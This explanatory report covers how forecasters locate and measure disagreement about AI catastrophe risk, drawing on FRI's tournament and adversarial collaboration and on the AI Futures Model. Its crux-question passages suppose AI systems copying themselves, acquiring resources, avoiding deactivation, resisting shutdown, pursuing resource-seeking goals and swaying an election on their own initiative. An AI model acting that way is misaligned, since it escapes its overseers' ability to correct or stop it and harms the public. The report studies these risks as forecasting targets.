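Here D is the sum of two KL divergences, one from each person's belief to the other's. It captures how much each would gain in forecasting score by adopting the other's view if the other were right. For two probabilities a and b, it simplifies to

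D = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

The weight c is a compromise probability for the crux event. Its odds are the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Nora's odds on the event are 3 to 7 and Sam's are 1 to 19, so c is 13%. With base-10 logarithms, D is 0.48 now, 0.56 if the event happens and 0.35 if it does not. The VOD is about 0.10, or 21% of the current disagreement.

The figure of 21% lies between the reductions in the gap that Nora and Sam expected, about 1% and 25%, but it rests on a 13% chance that neither of them believes and measures disagreement on a different scale. In percentage points, a "yes" would push Nora and Sam further apart. As a ratio, it would bring them closer, with Nora's probability falling from 200 times Sam's to 34 times. A "no" would narrow the gap in points but raise the ratio to about 270. VOD accounts for both kinds of gap, because D multiplies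 the difference in probabilities by the difference in log odds.

Unlike VOI, VOD can be negative, which means that a forecaster expects the answer to widen the disagreement. Suppose Nora's forecast on the main question is 20% and Sam's is 0.1%, and the crux question is whether researchers will solve a central problem in AI safety by 2030. Nora gives this a 30% chance, and her forecast would fall to 6% if it happened and rise to 26% if it did not. Sam gives it a 5% chance, and his forecast would stay at 0.1% either way. Nora expects the gap to stay the same on average, since her own average forecast is still 20% and Sam's will not move. Sam thinks the problem will probably remain unsolved, which would raise Nora's forecast, so he expects the gap to widen from 19.9 points to 24.9 on average. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question that is expected to widen the disagreement a *divergent crux*,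 and one that is expected to narrow it a *convergent crux*. They found both kinds for AI risk.

### Why one near-term question rarely settles a large disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of an almost perfect crux question. Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. By the VOD measure, learning whether it happens would remove more than 99% of their disagreement.

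This works because Alice and Bob agree on what the event would mean and because almost all the danger depends on whether it happens by 2030. Large disagreements rarely have both features. In the study, the best question resolving by 2030 would have removed only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

Part of the reason is that a "no" by 2030 often means "not yet". Nora's probability of catastrophe falls only to 14% because an AI system could still copy itself and resist shutdown in 2035 or 2050. A missed deadline is weaker evidence about outcomes that are further off.

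A "yes" may also leave most of the disagreement unresolved. Suppose catastrophe requires four independent steps, and Nora gives each step a 67% chance while Sam gives each 18%. Multiplying these probabilities gives overall forecasts of 20% for Nora and 0.1% for Sam. If they learn that the first step has happened, Nora's forecast rises to 30% and Sam's to 0.6%. Sam was much more surprised, but they are now 29 points apart and still disagree about the other three steps.

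Very low probabilities also limit how much someone can expect to change their mind. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a person at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to later holding a probability above 1%. By the same arithmetic, Sam can give at most a 1 in 200 chance to ever reaching Nora's 20%. So if one answer to a question would bring him all the way to her view, he must already be almost sure that the question will be answered differently. This follows from his forecast and does not mean he is stubborn.

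Finally, two people may imagine different events behind the same answer. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system holding out against governments, while a skeptic may picture a minor incident that only technically meets the question's wording. They would therefore draw different conclusions from a "yes".

Several questions together might settle more than any one of them. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for forecasts conditional on combinations of answers, so their results cannot show how much more.

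### When a parameter has no event to match

Some parameter cruxes translate easily into crux questions. The time horizon would reach 128 hours in a year with Ana's doubling time, but only about 40 hours with Ben's. They could ask whether the time horizon will exceed 70 hours by then, and the answer would be strong evidence about the doubling time.

Their other parameter crux, the horizon at which AI can do a programmer's whole job, is harder to test. No measurement of the horizon over the next year can show whether Ana's 256 hours or Ben's 16,384 hours is right. The first direct test comes when the horizon passes 256 hours and we can see whether AI can do the job. Ana forecasts that this will happen in 16 months, which is also when she expects full automation, so the crux question would resolve no earlier than the forecast it was supposed to inform.

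Other parameters affect many events but don't determine any of them alone. The likely crux between Erdil and Kokotajlo was how much extra progress comes from extra research effort when computing power stays fixed. AI companies usually increase both together, so a year of unusually fast progress could mean that research effort is very productive, that companies bought more chips, or that AI supplied more labour than anyone realised. Each explanation would mean revising a different parameter.

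A crux question and a model parameter on the same topic can seem to have opposite effects on risk. Suppose the question is whether the United States will pass strict AI regulations. In a model with an input for regulation, stricter rules might lower the risk if everything else stays the same. But someone who learned in 2030 that Congress had passed such rules might become more worried, because AI would probably have had to do something alarming first. Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants answered this way, taking into account everything they could infer from the event. The conditional forecasts therefore do not show whether participants thought regulation itself would help.

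People may also divide the problem into different parts. A post on the forum LessWrong, *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, makes this point about the FRI study. Asking everyone the same conditional questions shows which events matter most to whom, but people often disagree because they see the world differently. The post suggests putting one's own probabilities into another person's breakdown of the question. Sharing an explicit model allows much the same thing, and the model can include quantities that no forecasting question could resolve.

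### Can AI models find good crux questions?

Dai and colleagues tested how well eight language models could write crux questions for 293 questions on Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. The price of a bet is used as an estimate of the event's probability. For each Polymarket question, a model read up to ten news articles and wrote one crux question that should have an answer within a given 30-day period. A separate AI model then looked up the answer and when it became known.

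The score was the KL divergence between the average market price in the 24 hours before that time and the average in the 24 hours after. This avoids a practical difficulty with VOI, which depends on both possible answers even though only one happens. The average score over many questions estimates the VOI, so it describes a model's crux questions as a group, not individually.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, equivalent to a market moving from 50% to about 57%. Times chosen at random averaged 0.007 bits (50% to 55%), and the largest movement in each period, identifiable only in hindsight, averaged 0.129 bits (50% to 71%). Of the eight models, only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did significantly better than random timing.

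Models' scores correlated at 0.90 with their general capability, as measured by an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The correlation is strong, but it comes from only eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to systems from early 2026, and their scores ran only from 0.009 to 0.016. Newer models may well do better, but they were hard to include because Dai and colleagues used past events, and the latest models might already have learned the outcomes in training.

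Learning the answers to the good crux questions made forecasts more accurate. When Dai and colleagues told other AI forecasters the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's crux questions, the forecasters' average squared error on the original questions fell from 0.198 to 0.176.

Small differences in wording greatly affected scores. In one market, traders bet on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's question was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek V3.1's was whether they would both arrest and charge one. The first question scored 0.135 bits because the market moved sharply when police arrested two men. The second scored 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, when traders had already taken most of the news into account.

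Markets also move for unrelated reasons, and some of that movement ends up in the scores. A larger limitation for disputes over AI is that the benchmark measures VOI for a market as a whole, not VOD. The answer to a question could shift every trader's forecast by the same amount and leave the most optimistic and most pessimistic traders as far apart as before.

### Asking forecasters for their cruxes

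The language models that Reber and colleagues tested were poor at predicting where forecasts would disagree. The researchers gathered about 30 forecasts for each Metaculus question, with a separate web search for each forecast, and nine for each basketball game, all based on the same scouting reports. To find the cruxes, a model compared the forecasts in pairs and listed the factual questions on which they disagreed.

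The researchers pooled this list with the cruxes that a model had predicted without seeing any of the forecasts. They grouped questions about the same underlying fact and calculated the percentage of groups that contained questions from both lists. For basketball, this overlap was 13.4%, compared with 39.2% when they kept the groups but randomly shuffled which list each question came from. For Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. If the predicted cruxes had been a random sample of the same kinds of question as the discovered ones, the overlap would have been about as high as after shuffling. The much lower figures mean that the models consistently predicted different disagreements from the ones that arose.

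In a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, while one that emerged from the forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The overlap for basketball stayed at about 17% when the researchers asked for more specific cruxes, so vague predictions were only part of the problem. The models also had little special insight into their own reasoning, since they were at most slightly better at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts than those of another model.

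This suggests that it is risky to rely on cruxes that forecasters name before working through a forecast. Looking for cruxes in a single finished forecast worked better. The overlap in basketball was 18.8%, compared with 25.1% after shuffling, and for Metaculus the two figures were about the same. But a single forecast still missed many of the basketball cruxes found by comparing several. With people, the equivalent would be to have several forecasters write out their full reasoning and then look for where they diverge. If they share an explicit model, a parameter swap can also show how much each difference matters.

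Reber and colleagues did not take that last step. They counted every crux equally, so the questions the models missed may have been mainly ones that would hardly have changed the forecasts. A predicted crux can also be useful without being a source of disagreement. Suppose every forecast of whether Frontier Airlines will go bankrupt assumes the airline has enough cash. Its cash is then not a crux by this test, but news that it had run out would change every forecast.

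It is uncertain how far the result applies to people. The study had no human participants, and its main basketball runs used a small model. In the Metaculus part, the model that predicted the cruxes had not seen the search results the forecasts relied on, so it had little chance of naming some of the cruxes. Repeated forecasts by one model also differ partly by chance, and often over facts that someone could look up. Nora and Sam may have defended their views for years and heard the same objections many times, which could make them much better at saying what they disagree about.

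Someone who forecasts basketball games soon finds out which considerations mattered and can learn to name better cruxes, but nobody has had that kind of feedback on a forecast about 2100. People who have argued about AI risk for years may know which points they always argue over without knowing whether settling any of them would change their minds.

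## Tournaments and adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had people who disagreed about AI risk argue for weeks or months, and recorded how far their forecasts moved. It ran a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller *adversarial collaboration* in 2023, in which people who disagree settle in advance how they will investigate their dispute. Both times, the two sides' forecasts were far apart at the end.

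### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. FRI counted 169 participants, including 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and people who study existential risk at think tanks.

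Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but forecasts of human extinction by 2100 can't be scored in time to reward the forecasters. A few months before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) noted that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. For long-run questions, FRI therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predict other people's forecasts and score better the closer they come. FRI also gave prizes for good written arguments. Reciprocal scoring gives participants a reason to find out what the other group thinks but no reason to agree, since they can predict that group's median perfectly without changing their own forecast.

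The discussion widened in four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of biological risk that draws on the tournament's forecasts, describes most of the sequence. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, FRI merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and resubmitted individual forecasts. In the last stage, they could also read arguments from outside their own group before submitting final forecasts.

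The median AI expert ended with a forecast of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster ended with 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

Rosenberg and colleagues collected several complaints about the tournament from participants and commentators. Engagement fell over the months. Some participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and only some of the dozens of questions were about AI. One participant who took AI seriously admitted being unprepared for intelligent people who thought recent progress was mostly hype. The tournament also closed a month before the release of ChatGPT.

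The two groups disagreed less about what to do than about the level of risk. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Why neither side moved, according to the organisers

The organisers offered an explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. They write that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed each clue about the distant future as ideal Bayesian reasoners. It would be less so if participants had limited time and attention and looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did this more freely when a wrong forecast was less likely to embarrass them. Embarrassment is less likely with forecasts about 2100 than with forecasts about 2024,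 which can be checked much sooner.

The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, where events could soon prove them wrong. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

Neither finding is decisive. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it outperforms people should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's worry could come from spending time among worried colleagues, and someone who misjudges opinion isn't necessarily wrong about AI. Both findings also concern the proponents, although the skeptics did not change their views either. If distant deadlines let people believe what they like, that should apply equally to a superforecaster who says 0.38%.

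### Short-run accuracy did not settle it

If one side had turned out to be the better forecaster, the other might have had good reason to defer to it. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

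| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level Olympiad result by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, but these were not independent tests, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of language models would have missed on every one. The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that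 extended the current trend.

Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so neither skeptics nor proponents can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

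### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023, FRI tried to address the complaints about the tournament by giving fewer people more time on AI alone, with better-informed advocates. This was the study by Rosenberg and colleagues used earlier to explain VOI and VOD. FRI recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants whom it expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and most were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

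The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century in history, and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 candidate cruxes. FRI turned 33 into questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast, and four into questions that participants worked on for about an hour.

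The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median skeptic's probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

In percentage points, the gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of them lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave policy responses to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public had begun to pay attention, which would have happened without the study. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, one had come to think an AI takeover was more likely to stop short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Some skeptics raised their forecasts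 and others lowered them, and their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46% while their median rose. FRI had no comparison group that skipped the discussions, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the discussions and how much from outside events that spring.

### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: too little engagement or understanding, different expectations for the years to 2030, different expectations for the longer run, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

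They found moderate evidence against the first. At the end of the project, participants listed the best three arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. Both groups could explain, for example, that skeptics think killing everyone is very hard, and that concerned people doubt anyone will solve *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

Unfamiliarity with AI safety may still contribute to disagreement among AI experts more widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek them out. FRI's skeptics, however, spent weeks on the arguments, and their estimates stayed at about 0.1%.

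A reader commenting on FRI's summary of the study noticed that the skeptics, when summarising the concerned group's position, had left out its argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. This argument affects how each side calculates the risk. A concerned participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Teshi (all the names are aliases) explained that skeptics tend to list the steps to extinction and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the steps to survival and multiply those. If there are four steps and each has a 50% chance, the skeptics' method gives a 6% chance of extinction and the other method gives 94%. The two sides could therefore agree on the probability of every step and still be 88 percentage points apart because they structure the problem differently.

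### What each group said would change its mind

The question that did most to narrow the gap between skeptics and concerned participants was whether METR, or a similar group, will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues found that it was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

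| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gives the event a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, so the compromise probability is about 22%. That gives the 5% reduction in disagreement mentioned earlier, which Rosenberg and colleagues also express as about 1.2 of the 22.7 points. (Averaging the gaps directly in percentage points gives about 1.0.) All of the reduction comes from the reassuring answer, where the years go by without such a finding. Yael would then worry less, while Blake would hardly move either way.

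The two groups' lists of informative questions had little in common. Skeptics expected to learn most from whether the median superforecaster will put extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. They also wanted to know whether superforecasters will come to expect a technology that can kill everyone and whether an AI will have swayed an election on its own initiative. The concerned group expected to learn most from whether at least three of five named alignment researchers will have halved their estimates of the risk. The METR question and a war between major powers came next. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's median forecast to 2% but leave the skeptics' median unchanged.

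Both groups therefore ranked highest a question about whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this mostly reflects expected evidence rather than deference. If people whose reasoning you trust have become more worried by 2030, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. But such a question does little to show where the groups disagree, because it doesn't specify what those people would have seen. It can even widen the gap between the groups. The median skeptic would not react at all if the alignment researchers changed their minds, and Rosenberg and colleagues expected that question to drive the groups furthest apart.

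The median person in each group would learn nothing about the risk from some widely discussed developments, such as American economic growth averaging 4% a year until 2030 or a law requiring tests of AI systems before deployment.

Participants also forecast the chance of a much larger boom, with the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics, and every skeptic gave it a lower chance than every concerned participant did. Ten of the 22 participants thought such a boom would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four saw no difference. Both groups included people who held each of the first two views, but all four who saw no difference were skeptics. Some of the eight reasoned that people must have learned to control very powerful AI to get so much growth from it. If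 the skeptics had adopted the concerned group's growth forecast, some of them would have become more worried and others less.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer on a broader question over a longer period. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked for the chance of any of three bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, but the groups differed far more about when such an outcome would happen.

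| Period of the bad outcome | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns need not add up to 100%.)

The groups also disagreed about when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median date was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom said never. Skeptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of tasks that still need people. They also gave a 20% chance of a decision not to use powerful AI widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

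The groups' thousand-year figures agree partly because they add different worries together, so they don't show that the groups disagree mainly about timing. The skeptics' median for extinction that an AI intentionally causes by 2100 was 0.02%, against 12% for the other group. But the skeptics gave a higher probability to a large drop in well-being caused by people misusing AI, at 4% against 2%.

Several skeptics also thought their own forecasts were worryingly high. One called the risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes".

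### Why the forecasts stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on such arguments, and pointed out that many large mammals died out after a more intelligent species, humans, reached their continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would remain safe alongside something smarter.

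This describes well how the two groups argued, but it may not explain why they disagree. Another commenter on FRI's summary objected that nobody knows whether the concerned participants trust long arguments in general or only when the subject is AI. A third suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because history offers no example. If so, the preference for theory results from the forecast rather than causing it. Having the same people debate another subject would help distinguish these explanations, and Rosenberg and colleagues list that as future work.

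Motivated reasoning is harder to rule out, and other scientists' experience suggests it persists even in well-run collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in the behavioural sciences. About 34% said at least one side had changed its beliefs, 24% said neither had, and about 41% said it was complicated. Five scholars complained that their opponent had not moved far enough, and nobody said the results had favoured their opponent.

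Those figures probably make the method look more successful than it is, because everyone who replied came from a project that had produced a publication or was close to it. (Philip Tetlock, a co-author, also co-wrote both FRI studies.) Unlike FRI's participants, these scientists could also design an experiment and look at the result. They rarely gave up their theories even with new data, so it is not surprising that 22 people discussing the year 2100 did not give up theirs.

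Some of the scientists found out why they had disagreed, whether or not anyone's overall view changed. One reported that an analytical decision by their own team had partly caused the contradiction with an existing model. Another said the studies had shown when each side's intuition held.

Weak questions are another possible reason for FRI's result. The concerned group considered two versions of a question about AI killing large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, their median forecast of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37%. After about an hour on the longer version, it was 17%, lower than their forecast without any such incidents. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also said that particular AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet several lowered theirs within two months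 because of new attention from policymakers. If people are this unsure what would change their minds, the best question may have been among the 33 without anyone noticing. The estimate that the best question would close 5% of the gap is rough for the same reason.

The last explanation is that the two views differ too little about anything observable before 2030. Experts and superforecasters often agreed on short-run AI developments in the tournament, but the two groups in the collaboration often disagreed about them. The median concerned participant gave METR's finding a 25% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1%. For a set of published demonstrations that AI systems adopt goals such as acquiring resources, the medians were 65% and 14%. Resolving most of the groups' near-term disagreements would give neither side much information about 2100.

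That shortage of informative events probably explains most of the failure to converge. Even fair-minded forecasters could learn little about the end of the century from eight weeks of conversation. The shortage does not explain why the groups started so far apart. Worldview and motivated reasoning are more likely explanations for that, but neither study can separate them.

### Neither study tested a shared model

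Neither the tournament nor the collaboration gave participants a shared quantitative model. FRI offers online calculators for VOI and VOD, but they only score a question using probabilities that someone already holds, and have no equations for how AI develops. The tournament's background material listed earlier estimates of AI risk, including one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that multiplies the probabilities of several steps. One participant later recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's approach and put in their own numbers. They did this on their own initiative.

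The two studies therefore do not test whether shared models help people locate or resolve a disagreement. No controlled comparison exists. An experiment could randomly assign pairs of forecasters who disagree to discussion alone or to discussion with a shared model, then measure how well each pair identifies the source of their disagreement and how far their forecasts move. Until someone runs such an experiment, FRI's results, including the failure of discussion to produce agreement, are not evidence for or against shared models.

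Discussion alone partly located the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources: how long AI will take to far exceed people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. Any of these could be an input to a model. Nobody measured how much of the 20-point gap each one accounts for, which a parameter swap would estimate.

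### Agreeing on dates but not on risk

FRI's published medians are enough for one rough swap. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. If AI can cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 only when powerful AI exists by then,

risk = chance of powerful AI by 2100 × chance of catastrophe given powerful AI

The median skeptic gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. Dividing their overall estimates of catastrophic risk, 0.12% and 20%, by these figures gives about 0.13% and 23% for the chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists. If the skeptics adopted the concerned group's figure for the arrival of powerful AI, their overall estimate would stay at about 0.12%, but if they instead adopted its figure for catastrophe once powerful AI exists, their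 estimate would rise to about 20%. The calculation treats each group's medians as if they came from one person, but the difference between the two results is too large for that to matter much.

Timing can still be a crux if the milestone is more demanding. The skeptics expected powerful AI this century but did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force in the world until 2450. In a model built around that second milestone, the date would explain much more of the gap. In the tournament, when superforecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence or a similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median forecast of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, which is still only a third of the AI experts' 3%.

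Experts and superforecasters on a more recent FRI panel, polled in April and May 2026, gave similar median forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

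These median dates are compatible with a large gap on risk, because two people can expect the same AI in the same year and disagree about whether it will have dangerous goals. They may not even agree on timing as closely as the medians suggest. Suppose one forecaster thinks the milestone is 95% likely this century and another thinks it is 60% likely, and their median dates, if it happens this century, are 2050 and 2047. The first then gives a 47.5% chance of AI reaching the milestone by 2050, while the second, despite the earlier median, gives only a 30% chance by 2047.

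The 2026 figures are also hard to compare with those from 2022 and 2023. FRI chose the collaboration's participants because they disagreed strongly, so a panel recruited in another way could show more agreement even if nobody had changed their mind. The milestones also differ, since outperforming top professionals in every desk job is more demanding than exceeding ordinary human performance in 95% of domains. To find out whether the gap on risk has narrowed, FRI would need to ask the same people to forecast both a date and a risk, and then to estimate the risk again assuming the other group's date is right.

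## Forecasters who share a model

In 2023, FRI put its tournament forecasts into an existing model, Cotra's Biological Anchors, which compares the computing power needed to train an AI of human ability with what a developer could afford in a given year. FRI kept Cotra's estimates of the computing power needed because the tournament had no question about it. It replaced inputs that determine what a developer could afford, including the price of computing power, the cost of the largest training run and the growth of spending on such runs.

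Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The superforecasters' figures implied a cost of $35 million in 2025, doubling every 8.4 years to about $275 million in 2050. With their inputs, the model's median date moved from 2050 to about 2090.

The spending forecast could be checked quickly. In April 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so spending had already passed the figure forecast for 2025.

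FRI also compared the tournament's inputs with those Epoch AI used in its own model. Growth in spending made the most difference to the date, closely followed by the rate of algorithmic progress. FRI found it harder to explain why the inputs differed. Epoch AI had used research that appeared after the tournament closed, and the tournament's questions were worded differently. The exercise also used the superforecasters' numbers without finding out whether they accepted Cotra's equations, so none of them had endorsed the 2090 date.

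In the playground for Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, users could change the computing power needed to automate all research tasks, the growth of investment and how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. They could also change the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. The model measures this gap in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Someone who expects a slow takeoff would widen the gap. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, widening the gap from 10,000-fold to 100-million-fold would increase the time needed to cross it from four years to eight.

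Skeptics could have used the playground to show which of Davidson's values they rejected, but there seems to be no published case of this. The best-documented revision came from new data. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed, and updated figures move his model's median from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

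The AI Futures Model has a fuller record of use, mostly because its own builders disagree and publish their separate settings.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The model describes a single leading AI company. Its core is the feedback loop between AI and AI research, with effective compute as the measure of how capable the AI is:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

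growth rate of software efficiency ∝ research effort / (software efficiency)^β

The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, doubling research effort would permanently double the growth rate. With a positive β, the company needs more and more effort to keep growing at the same rate. The model uses separate forecasts for the company's computing power and human staff, both of which grow more slowly in later years.

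The first of the model's three stages ends with an *automated coder*, an AI so good at programming that the company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. To place this milestone, the builders convert METR's trend in time horizons from calendar time to effective compute, then extrapolate until the horizon reaches the length they think an automated coder needs. Up to that point, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. Automating more tasks lets researchers run more experiments, but by default four times as much coding labour only doubles the speed of coding, and the experiments still need chips.

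In stage two, AI automates research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In Lifland's original settings, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile of taste gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own. This raises the company's average taste only slightly at first, because AI replaces the weakest researchers first. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and people are no longer needed for the research.

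In stage three, AI improves itself. The builders ask whether better research taste could by itself make progress accelerate, without more chips or better coding. Let m be the number of doublings in research taste for each doubling of effective compute. If b is the ratio of each doubling time of research speed to the one before, then

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

If m is greater than β, b is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. With Lifland's median values, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. But b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's inputs. Even when taste alone does not produce acceleration, AI can still reach superintelligence through extra computing power, but more slowly.

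### Which inputs matter most

At launch, the five main sliders on the model's website controlled its most influential inputs. The predicted date of the automated coder is especially sensitive to the current doubling time of the time horizon, how much easier or harder each doubling gets, and the time horizon an automated coder needs. The time from there to superintelligence depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

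An exchange with an early user shows how the sliders can settle a small dispute. The user noticed that weakening the acceleration in time horizons also lengthened takeoff, from 2.7 years to more than four, even though time horizons were supposed to affect only stage one. One of the builders suspected that takeoff took longer because it began later, when companies add computing power more slowly.

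To test this, the builder produced almost the same delay in two ways. With weaker acceleration, the automated coder arrived in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. With the current doubling time lengthened to 9.5 months instead, they arrived in December 2039 and February 2044. Takeoff took four years and two months in both runs, which supported the builder's explanation. The builder then noticed that the shape of the automation curve might also contribute, but thought computing power was probably the larger factor.

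That question was about how the model behaves, so the model could answer it. Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree about the world.

### Lifland's and Kokotajlo's settings

The table shows the two forecasters' views at the end of 2025. The horizon is the length of task that AI would complete 80% of the time.

| | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the horizon | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |
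| Horizon an automated coder needs | about 125 years | 3 years |
| Automated coder, model's median | late 2030 | 2029 |
| Automated coder, all-things-considered median | mid-2032 | 2029 or 2030 |
| From automated coder to superintelligence | about 2 years | about 1 year |

(The takeoff times are the forecasters' own medians, from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.)

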